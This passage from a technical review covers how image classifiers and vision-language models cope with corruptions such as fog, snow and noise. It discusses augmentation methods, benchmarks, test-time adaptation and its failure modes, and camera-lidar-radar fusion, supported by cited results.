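| Learned noise, separate pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, 3 × 3 patches | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise (patches) and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by almost 5 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which contain Gaussian noise. Noise from a learned generator improved on this by less than a point. Allowing the generator to produce patches of up to 3 × 3 pixels helped with artificial snow, probably because small blotches look like flakes. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points below a ResNet-50 with standard training.

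The generator can also be used to attack a trained classifier. After training each classifier, Rusak and colleagues fitted new generators to it and measured how large the noise had to be before the classifier failed on a typical image. The next table gives these sizes as Euclidean distances. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 39 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that can change each colour value by at most a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

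| Training | Gaussian noise that causes an error | Learned noise that causes an error | Accuracy under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 28.6% |

Training on Gaussian noise nearly doubled the amount of Gaussian noise the network could tolerate. But a generator fitted to the new network still fooled it with noise less than half that size, as one had with the ordinary network. Training on learned noise narrowed this gap considerably, because the network had already seen noise from many generators. It hardly helped against the pixel attack, which can change each pixel separately. An adversarially trained network reached 58.5% accuracy under that attack, but only about 60% on clean images.

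### AugMix and DeepAugment

Instead of one well-chosen distortion, a developer can use a random mixture of many. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build the mixture from simple edits such as rotating an image, shifting it or reducing its number of tones. They excluded noise, blur and changes to brightness or contrast, because these appear in the ImageNet-C test. For each training image, the method works as follows:

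1. Choose one to three edits at random and apply them one after another. Do this three times, always starting from the original, to get three altered images.
2. Average the three images with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original image, again in a random proportion.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixed version.
5. Run the network on the original and both versions, and penalise it for wrong answers on the original and for disagreement among the three.

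Long chains of edits can make an image unrecognisable. Blending in the original limits the damage while preserving variety.

The loss is

loss(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives to each class for the three images, y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. To compute it, take the average M of the three sets of probabilities, measure how far each set is from M with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and average the three results:

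JS = ⅓·[KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for the first version and 0.3 for the second. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.19. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the divergence would be zero. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so only the first term keeps the network from giving the same wrong answer for all three.

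Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of edits alone reduced it to 17.0%, mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the disagreement penalty reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the training data more varied.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4. However, the ordinary ResNet-50 in this comparison was worse than the one in the original benchmark paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich, especially in artificial weather:

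| Corruption | ResNet-50 in the benchmark paper | ResNet-50 in the AugMix paper | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 79 | 65 |
| Snow | 78 | 86 | 75 |
| Frost | 75 | 81 | 72 |
| Fog | 66 | 75 | 67 |
| Brightness | 57 | 65 | 58 |
| All 15 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 68.4 |

Compared with the earlier network, AugMix gains 15 points on Gaussian noise and 3 on snow, but nothing on fog. The gain on noise is therefore well established, but the gain on weather depends heavily on which ordinary network is used as the baseline. AugMix also made answers steadier, reducing the flip rate on the ImageNet-P snow sequences from 66 to 38.

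Rusak and colleagues point out that one of AugMix's edits, which reduces the number of tones, still produces images that look much like JPEG-compressed ones, and JPEG compression is one of the 15 test corruptions.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with their real blurry photographs, uses neural networks to vary the training images. It passes each image through a network that normally compresses and restores images, and through another that normally sharpens them, while randomly disturbing the networks' internal values, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The object usually remains recognisable, but its texture and colours change in ways that no one has to design by hand. The method also works with untrained networks.

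Part of the gain from combining DeepAugment with AugMix disappears on unfamiliar corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues showed.

### Why CLIP is more robust

More photographs can also add variety, but they don't always. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images, its error rate on the paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet-R fell by only 1.1 percentage points, about a tenth of the gain from DeepAugment and AugMix. Training on a billion Instagram pictures helped, but the researchers attribute the improvement to the renditions that Instagram contains and ImageNet excludes.

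CLIP brought a much larger change. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and different for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a toucan" and picks the closest match.

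Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of this difference: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text descriptions in classification, and the training objective that compares matching and mismatched pairs of images and captions.

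Earlier research largely ruled out the number of training images as a source of effective robustness, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a network's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They used CLIP's method to train networks on the photographs and this text, and compared them with training on the usual class labels for the same photographs. The caption-trained networks followed roughly the same relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy as other ImageNet networks, so captions alone did not make them more robust.

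They also tried the reverse, training a network on a varied collection of 15 million web images without a language model. The network learned first from the images alone, then from class labels that a program had assigned by searching the captions for class names. It was about as accurate as a network trained with CLIP's method. In all their experiments, only changing the training images greatly increased effective robustness. They conclude that captions help indirectly, because developers who can use whatever text accompanies an image don't need to label it, so they can collect a much wider range of images.

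This is good evidence that variety matters, but it doesn't settle the question. The most accurate network trained on the recovered captions classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly, so captions might matter more in stronger networks. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses these experiments and still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. The five shifts that Fang and colleagues used include sketches, unusual viewpoints and renditions, but none tests weather. If variety is the main cause, training on web images should help in fog to the extent that some of them show fog, but this remains a prediction.

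Later training can undo some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which a network's effective robustness declined almost steadily as researchers fine-tuned it for a particular task. A company that adapts a web-trained model to its own clear-weather recordings could lose some of the model's robustness.

A gap in fine-tuning data can also keep a model from using what it has already learned. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vision-language model LLaVA-NEXT could identify dog breeds. A simple classifier using the output of the model's image encoder was right 90.4% of the time, but the model's written answers were right only 31.0% of the time. The researchers suspect the fine-tuning data, since dog breeds made up only 0.17% of the examples for LLaVA. So even if an image encoder recognises a car in snow, the full model may not answer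 correctly.

### Current vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 freely available models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The largest has 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. The benchmark has 42 corruptions, each at three severities, and seven simple changes without severity levels, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions about everyday images from MMBench and 532 harder exam questions from MMMU-Pro. The main results are averages over nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first.

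How damaged an image looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, darkening images to a tenth of their brightness reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest glass blur, which moves pixels around locally, reduced it by 8.1. Enlarging images sixfold by interpolation lowered accuracy by up to 34 points, and strong elastic distortion lowered it by 23 to 29.

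The overall average loss of 1.6 points from darkening is uncertain. A separate table lists an average loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, so the other six models would have to average about 0.4. Both 1.6 and 4.0 are well below the loss from mild glass blur.

Within a single corruption, severity was a better guide to loss of accuracy on MMBench, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 between the two. Glass blur was an exception, because its mildest level reduced accuracy the most. Its levels differ in the amount of smoothing, and heavier smoothing may partly hide the displaced pixels.

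Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to displaced pixels because their image encoders split each image into small square patches. Moving pixels changes the pattern inside a patch, whereas darkening mostly preserves it. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

Sensor noise had a moderate effect that varied between model families. The strongest shot noise lowered scores by 5.1 points for Qwen models, 5.6 for Molmo, 12.4 for InternVL and 12.9 for Gemma. The mildest Gaussian noise made almost no difference.

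The paper gives a combined weather score for fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter. Like the mCE, it is relative to a reference model, here Gemma. The table also shows each model's errors on clean images as a percentage of Gemma's, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Clean images | Weather | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63 | 64 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67 | 69 | 64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74 | 78 | 80 |
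| Molmo2-8B | 79 | 77 | 70 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 93 | 99 | 94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The weather scores are within 6 points of the clean scores for all nine models. Artificial weather therefore seems to multiply every model's errors by a similar factor, and a buyer could have ranked the models almost as well by their clean accuracy. In noise, the Qwen and Molmo models do better than expected from their clean accuracy.

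At the highest severity, no artificial weather corruption was among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench, so snow or fog lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by at most 5.7 points and no model's by more than 12.7. But the only setting listed for fog is its opacity, so the fog probably does not vary with distance, like the ImageNet-C fog that poorly predicted performance in real fog.

Results also depend on the task. In the benchmark, heavy JPEG compression lowered Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points. In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) had older models write captions and found that heavy JPEG compression and motion blur were among the most damaging changes. Their study was small, and they may have compressed the images more, but captioning also requires a model to find the right details without a list of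 possible answers.

### Right answers without a picture

A vision-language model can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images altogether. The nine models still answered about 42% of MMBench questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro they managed about 24%, although guessing among ten options would give 10%. The rest of their accuracy depends on the image, and the researchers call this part the *visual gain*:

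VG = (accuracy on clean images) − (accuracy without images)

They then divide the accuracy lost to a corruption by the visual gain. This *relative corruption error* is the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removes.

Suppose a driving model has to choose the right action in each scene, and "slow down" is correct in 60% of them. A model that always chooses "slow down" scores 60% without using the images. If a better model scores 70% in clear weather and 65% in fog, the five-point drop is half of what the model gained from its camera. Its answers in fog may sound as confident and sensible as its answers in clear weather. A test of a driving model should therefore include questions that can't be answered by guessing the most common action, and a run without images.

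In the benchmark, models sometimes scored lower with a corrupted image than with no image. Strong elastic distortion lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MMMU-Pro by 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 points it gained from having the clean image.

Writing out the reasoning first didn't prevent corruption from lowering accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 35.2% of the clean MMMU-Pro questions correctly, and a version trained to reason at length answered 50.0%. Under the corruption that hurt each model most, they lost 9.0 and 23.1 points, falling to 26.2% and 26.9%, so the reasoning version lost almost all of its advantage.

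Saxena and colleagues expect robots controlled by vision-language models to inherit these weaknesses, although they tested no robots. Sensitivity to displaced pixels could matter more when controlling a robot than when answering questions about images. A model can correctly answer that a cup is on the table even if it misjudges the cup's position by a few centimetres, but a gripper that relies on the same estimate will miss. The robot's next image also depends on its last movement, so one error can lead to others.

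Saxena and colleagues recommend adding flipped, stretched, resized and blurred images to the training data. This applies AugMix's approach of training on altered images to the changes that now cause the largest losses.

Training on more varied data would probably not stop an attacker. In the benchmark, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 levels on the 0 to 255 scale lowered no model's accuracy by more than 12.7 points. The two-level attack by Malik and colleagues reduced LLaVA's caption score almost to zero. The models and tasks differ, so the two losses aren't directly comparable, but the attack did far more damage with much smaller changes. Saxena and colleagues also cite demonstrations in which altered images caused multimodal models to produce unsafe text despite their safeguards, a kind of failure that a benchmark of accuracy in snow and noise doesn't measure.

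## Adapting the model while it runs

A car may drive through fog for twenty minutes. At 30 frames per second, its camera records 36,000 images in that time. The images are unlabelled, but together they show how the fog has changed the camera's output, and software can use them to adjust the network during the drive. This is called *test-time adaptation*. It suits fog because fog lasts and, unlike an attacker, doesn't change in response to the adjustment.

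The usual ImageNet-C evaluation doesn't let the network adapt, so the network has to classify every foggy image as if it had never received one before. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that the resulting scores underestimate how well networks could do in the many applications where a corruption persists.

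### Correcting the stored statistics

Inside an image network, each *channel* responds to some pattern, such as a vertical edge. Many networks rescale the values in each channel with *batch normalisation*:

z′ = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is a value in the channel, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. After training, μ and σ normally stay fixed at their values for the training data. Fog weakens edges, which lowers the edge channel's mean and standard deviation, so the stored values are too high.

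Schneider and colleagues estimate the mean μₜ and variance σₜ² from n current images and blend them with the stored training values μₛ and σₛ²:

μ̄ = N/(N + n)·μₛ + n/(N + n)·μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n)·σₛ² + n/(N + n)·σₜ²

The number N sets the weight of the training values, as if N training images were added to the current ones. With N = 0, the network uses only values from the current images, and with a very large N, it hardly adapts.

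Suppose an edge channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, but a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in fog. The outline of a car produces a value of 18 in clear air and 8 in fog. In clear air, normalisation (before γ and β) turns the 18 into (18 − 10)/4 = 2, a strong edge. In fog, the stored training statistics turn the 8 into (8 − 10)/4 = −0.5, weaker than an average edge, while the fog's own statistics turn it into (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Blending the stored statistics with those from 48 current images, using N = 16, gives a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 7. The 8 then becomes about 0.9, roughly halfway between −0.5 and 2.

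The table shows ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) on ImageNet-C for different numbers of images and three values of N. Without adaptation, the error is 76.7.

| Current images (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

One image is a poor sample because its statistics can be unusual in any weather, as with a picture of a white wall. With N = 1, a single image counts for half of the blend, and adapting to it is much worse than not adapting. With N = 16, even one image helps, and beyond about 32 images the choice of N matters little. ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images and to 50.7% with all 50,000. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues,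 2020) reports almost the same gain, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and finds that about 32 images are enough for a large improvement.

A car can keep a running average of μ and σ and update it with each frame, without collecting a batch first. Schneider and colleagues report that this works nearly as well as using the whole dataset, even with one image at a time. However, they recommend shuffling the images, which a car can't do with its frames. Sixty consecutive frames of one street vary much less than sixty unrelated photographs.

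Adaptation also helped networks trained on more varied data. It reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4. This suggests that corrupted images still contain much of the information the network needs, but at the wrong scale.

The method works only when the current images share a shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, it reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It also helped little on ObjectNet, where objects appear from unfamiliar angles, and barely helped a larger network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, whose mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6.

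These results may overstate the benefit in real fog. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, so one mean and one standard deviation per channel can largely correct it. In real fog, a correction that suits a car 20 metres away is too weak for a car 100 metres away.

### Tent and the pull towards one answer

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust the scale γ and shift β as well. They have no labels, so they adjust them to make the network's predictions more confident. Their measure of uncertainty is the *entropy*

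H = −Σ p·log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network gives to each class. For two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 the entropy is 0.67, for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and for 1 and 0 it is zero. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions tend to be right more often, and because entropy rises as corruption gets worse.

For each batch of images, Tent:

1. calculates μ and σ from the batch in every normalisation layer;
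2. classifies the images and calculates the entropy of the predictions;
3. changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy;
4. keeps the new γ and β for the next batch.

The parameters that Tent updates make up less than 1% of the network. On ImageNet-C, correcting only the normalization statistics gave an average error rate of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. On the most severe CIFAR-10-C images, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with corrected statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so correcting the statistics produced most of the improvement there.

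A network can have low entropy and still be wrong. If it labels every image "toucan" with complete confidence, it has the lowest possible entropy, zero. Wang and colleagues expected that using the same γ and β for a whole batch would prevent this, since no image then gets its own adjustment. But shared parameters can still push all images towards one class. If the network starts to favour "toucan", lowering the entropy makes it more confident in those answers, so it favours "toucan" even more when the next batch arrives.

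The risk is greatest when many of the model's initial predictions are wrong. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate on the photographs rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Small batches, mixed weather and sorted classes

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation under three conditions that a deployed system might face: images that arrive one at a time, a mixture of corruptions, and images sorted by class. All three distort the batch statistics. If every image in a batch shows a car, for example, a channel that responds to cars has a high mean, and subtracting that mean removes the signal that identifies the cars.

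*Group normalisation* and *layer normalisation* avoid the problem because they calculate the mean and variance within each image, not across the batch. Layer normalisation is standard in vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides a picture into patches. The table gives percentage accuracy on the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, where guessing would score 0.1%. SAR is the method Niu and colleagues propose.

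| Network | Method | One at a time | Mixed corruptions | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | Tent | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | None | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | Tent | 21.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| | SAR | 34.5 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | None | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| | Tent | 47.7 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
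| | SAR | 56.3 | 57.1 | 58.0 |

Tent was less fragile on models without batch normalisation, but it could still lower their accuracy. When images were sorted by class, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy in artificial fog from 47.4% to 69.3% but lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 33.6% to 1.8%. In artificial snow, it lowered the transformer's accuracy from 15.8% to 7.7%.

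Niu and colleagues watched a network collapse into giving every image the same label. Just before it did, the gradients that drive the adjustment suddenly grew, and then they shrank almost to zero. SAR therefore has three safeguards:

- It skips images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum, because their predictions are unreliable and often cause large gradients.
- It looks for values of γ and β at which the entropy stays low even after the worst small change to them, so that one bad image does less damage.
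- It restores the original γ and β when the average entropy falls suspiciously low, which is a sign of collapse.

The last safeguard raised the transformer's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% in snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% in frost. *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 paper that extends SAR, reports that a collapsing network's internal features become highly correlated. The paper's method regularises those features as well.

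Another way to avoid collapse is to reset the network after each image. MEMO adjusts the network to give more consistent answers across altered copies of an image, then discards the adjustment before the next image. But it took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images, or 1.1 seconds each, while SAR took 115 seconds in total. DDA does not change the network and instead uses an image generator to make each input look more like the training data. It was even slower than MEMO, and its results depended on the corruption. For the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, it raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 17.9% to 42.5% but lowered it in fog from 33.6% to 13.7%.

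### Collapse after many hours

An adaptation method can work for an hour and fail later. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested for this on sequences of 7.5 million images, equivalent to almost three days of video at 30 frames per second. In each sequence, one corruption gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain. The researchers chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would have about the same accuracy throughout. If an adapting network gets worse, the cause is therefore its adaptation, not harder images.

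The table gives average accuracy on the sequences of medium difficulty. CoTTA and EATA both include safeguards against collapse. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the network's weights to their original values at every step. EATA skips uncertain or repetitive images and keeps the weights close to their original values.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% |
| Statistics of the current batch only | 27.9% |
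| Tent | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 7.7% |
| EATA | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 38.9% |

RDumb adapts much as EATA does, but instead of restraining the weights it restores the original network after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It beat every more elaborate method. Of the earlier methods that adjust parameters, only EATA did better than no adaptation here. With a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted network and 50.2% for RDumb. Correcting only the statistics gains less, but it can't accumulate errors because each batch starts afresh.

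A fixed schedule may reset a network that is working well or leave a failing one in place too long. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when the entropy or distribution of its predictions drifts too far. On sequences of a million images, this was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than fixed resets.

All these methods have settings, such as the size of each adjustment, and published results can depend on settings that a user couldn't have found without labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Cygert, Sójka, Trzciński and their co-authors chose the settings without using the test labels. Only one method was robust to that choice, and it resets the network at every step. Selection strategies worked consistently only when they used either a few labelled test images or the original training data. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*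 (2021) had already found that well-tuned simple methods can match sophisticated ones.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved beyond batch normalisation to transformers and CLIP. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method raises CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 24.5% to 36.1%, 5.4 points above the best competing method. The method was the most accurate on all 15 corruptions, but its own developers made the comparison. Even so, the result suggests that adaptation can still help a model trained on hundreds of millions of varied images, although the Instagram results might have implied otherwise.

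Tests have also become more demanding. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests the three difficult conditions from Niu and colleagues as well as the easy one. *ADVMEM* (2025) tracks individual objects over time and varies the severity of the corruption, as changing weather would. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026), half of each batch belongs to none of the network's classes. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares methods separately for each corruption and severity, because an average can hide the conditions in which adaptation does harm.

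An independent comparison by Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, adds time limits. Most tests wait for the network to finish adapting before they supply the next image, but a camera doesn't wait. For a system with hard deadlines, the researchers calculate

U = α·a

where α is the share of batches that the system processes in time and a is its accuracy on them. Suppose that a frame arrives every 50 milliseconds and an unadapted network keeps up with 60% accuracy. A method that needs 75 milliseconds per frame processes only two thirds of them, so it would have to be right on more than 90% of those to be worthwhile.

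Sreeram and colleagues ran nine methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, combining 15 corruptions with 16 kinds of time limit. The method that usually won without a time limit lost in 211 of these 240 tests, and no other method won consistently. Rankings also changed in further tests with a vision transformer and other hardware. Developers therefore have to compare methods on the computer that will run them and can't rely on rankings collected from the literature. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, takes its figures from the original papers and earlier joint benchmarks and doesn't retest the methods.

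### When some of the inputs are hostile

An ordinary network classifies each image independently, so an attacker has to alter the image they want misclassified. Adaptation removes this independence. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that a few malicious images in a batch can corrupt the predictions on the unaltered ones. On ImageNet-C, when 5% of the batch was malicious, the attacker could make the network assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen unaltered image in more than 92% of attempts.

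This attacker was powerful because they knew the network's parameters and could read the other images in the batch. An insider at an online service that processes many users' pictures together may realistically have such access. It is less realistic for a car that adapts only to its own camera, although other people can still influence what the camera records. Ordinary weather can also produce a few odd frames that distort the statistics, but nobody selects them for their effect on the network.

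Wu and colleagues propose two ways to limit the influence of the batch. The first is to blend in the training statistics, which the attacker can't change, as in the formula by Schneider and colleagues. This gives up some of the benefit in bad weather. With a batch of eight images, raising N from 16 to 128 reduces the weight of the current images from a third to about 6%, but raises the mCE from 65.6 to 69.4. The second is to rely less on the current batch's statistics in the later layers, where the attack has the most effect.

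A third approach is to start from an adversarially trained network, which was effective when combined with the more robust statistics. But adversarial training often lowers accuracy in fog, which adaptation was meant to help with. *MedBN* (2024) proposes a different form of normalisation and mainly considers an attacker whose knowledge includes the defence and the correct labels.

Methods that adapt to one image and then discard the adjustment avoid the risk, since no image can affect the prediction for another. Wu and colleagues note that these methods are usually less accurate than methods that adapt to a batch.

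### When to let a model adapt

Adaptation is appropriate when the operator can trust the source of the images, as with a sealed factory camera whose lens slowly collects dust. It is a poor choice for a public website where anyone can upload pictures, unless the service adapts to each user's images separately or discards each adjustment after use.

The shift also has to last longer than the network takes to measure it. A batch of 64 frames takes about two seconds to record at 30 frames per second. A bank of fog lasts much longer than that, but a flash of glare on a bend may end before the network adjusts, and the adjustment would then be wrong for the clear road that follows. The recent frames should also show reasonably varied scenes. A car waiting behind a lorry records thousands of nearly identical images, so it would do better to pause adaptation until it moves.

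Finally, the operator needs a way to undo the adaptation. A copy of the original statistics, γ and β takes little memory because they are a small part of the network. RDumb's schedule would restore them about every 36 minutes at 30 frames per second, but Press and colleagues chose that interval using artificial corruptions, so a developer should test it on real recordings. Correcting only the statistics is the safer first step, and adjusting γ and β is worth the added risk only if it clearly improves accuracy on labelled recordings of bad weather.

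Tent lowers the entropy of a model's predictions whether they are right or wrong, so low entropy is not a reliable sign that adaptation is working. If a car is designed to slow down when its network becomes uncertain, Tent could keep it from slowing down in fog too thick for any adjustment to help.

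## Extra sensors, detecting a degraded view and handing over control

When fog is very thick or ice covers the lens, the camera image no longer contains the information a network needs, and neither training nor adaptation can restore it. The vehicle may be able to get that information from another sensor. Otherwise it has to detect that the image is inadequate and slow down, stop or hand control to a driver.

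### Two sensors that fail together

Suppose a car has two sensors, each blind 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are blind at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. For someone who drives 500 hours a year, that is 3 minutes a year.

If fog causes half of each sensor's outages and always blinds both sensors, it blinds both in 0.5% of hours. Their other outages coincide by chance in only about 0.0025% of hours, so the total stays at about 0.5%, or 2.5 hours a year. That is 50 times as long as with independent outages.

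A second sensor with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than a reliable one with the same weaknesses. If the car's second sensor were blind in 2% of hours, independently of the first, both would be blind at once in only 0.02% of hours. This is the main reason for combining a camera with radar, which fog hardly affects.

A driver is a poor backup for a camera in fog or low sun, because human eyes use the same light and these conditions can blind both.

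### Seeing Through Fog

*Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Late fusion processes each sensor's data in a separate network and combines the results near the end, while early fusion combines the data at the start. Either way, a network trained in clear weather learns that a car in the camera image usually produces lidar points too, but in fog those points may be missing or in the wrong place.

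For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. They labelled about 5,500 frames from clear weather, 1,000 from light fog, 1,000 from dense fog and 4,000 from snow or rain. They considered this too little bad-weather data for training, so they trained only on clear frames and used the rest for testing.

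Their car carried a camera, lidar, radar and a *gated camera*, which sends out a flash of infrared laser light and opens its shutter after a short delay. Light that nearby fog droplets scatter back arrives too early to appear in the image. For an object 50 metres away, the delay is about a third of a microsecond.

To decide how much to trust each sensor, their network uses entropy. The formula is the one that Tent uses for predictions, −Σ p·log p, but here p is the share of pixels in a 16 × 16 patch that have a given brightness. A uniformly grey patch has an entropy of zero. A patch whose pixels are spread evenly over eight brightness levels has an entropy of 2.1, and if fog squeezes them into two levels, it drops to 0.7. The network:

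1. calculates the entropy around each point in each sensor's data;
2. turns it into weights between 0 and 1, using a conversion learned in training;
3. multiplies the combined features from all sensors by these weights, which can weaken regions that contain little information;
4. passes the result back to the branches that process the individual sensors, and repeats the exchange at several depths.

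During training, Bijelic and colleagues switched off sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, so the network could learn to work without a sensor before it received any data from fog.

The table gives average precision for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Method | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
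| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Late fusion | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Fusion at several depths, without entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| The same, with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, late fusion of camera and lidar scored almost 10 points lower than the camera alone because the lidar was failing. With entropy weighting, fusion scored 3 points higher than the camera.

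The camera alone scored slightly higher in dense fog than in clear air. This doesn't mean that fog helps cameras, because Bijelic and colleagues point out that scenes in bad weather can be simpler, for example with fewer cars on the road and less overlap between them. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods in the same weather than for comparing kinds of weather.

They also report that their method improves on the next-best fusion variant by 9.69 points in dense fog. That figure matches the method's lead over a simple early-fusion network at the easiest difficulty level. At that level, the camera alone scored 87.9 and the full method 87.7, so the extra sensors did not improve the score for the easiest cars.

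### Fusion in real snow and fog since 2025

Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025), in *SAMFusion*, used the same recordings to test a newer network that locates objects in three dimensions. It combines the same four kinds of sensor, giving more weight to lidar at short range and to radar at long range. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, its average precision was 41.5 in snow and 34.3 in fog, compared with 25.8 and 17.1 for the best competing methods.

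Those competitors used only a camera and lidar, so the comparison mixes the effect of the design with that of the extra sensors. Daytime tests on distant pedestrians partly separate the two effects. The score was 28.6 with a camera and lidar, 35.0 with radar added, and 35.6 with the gated camera added as well. It reached 40.2 only when the network also used the gated images to propose where a pedestrian might be.

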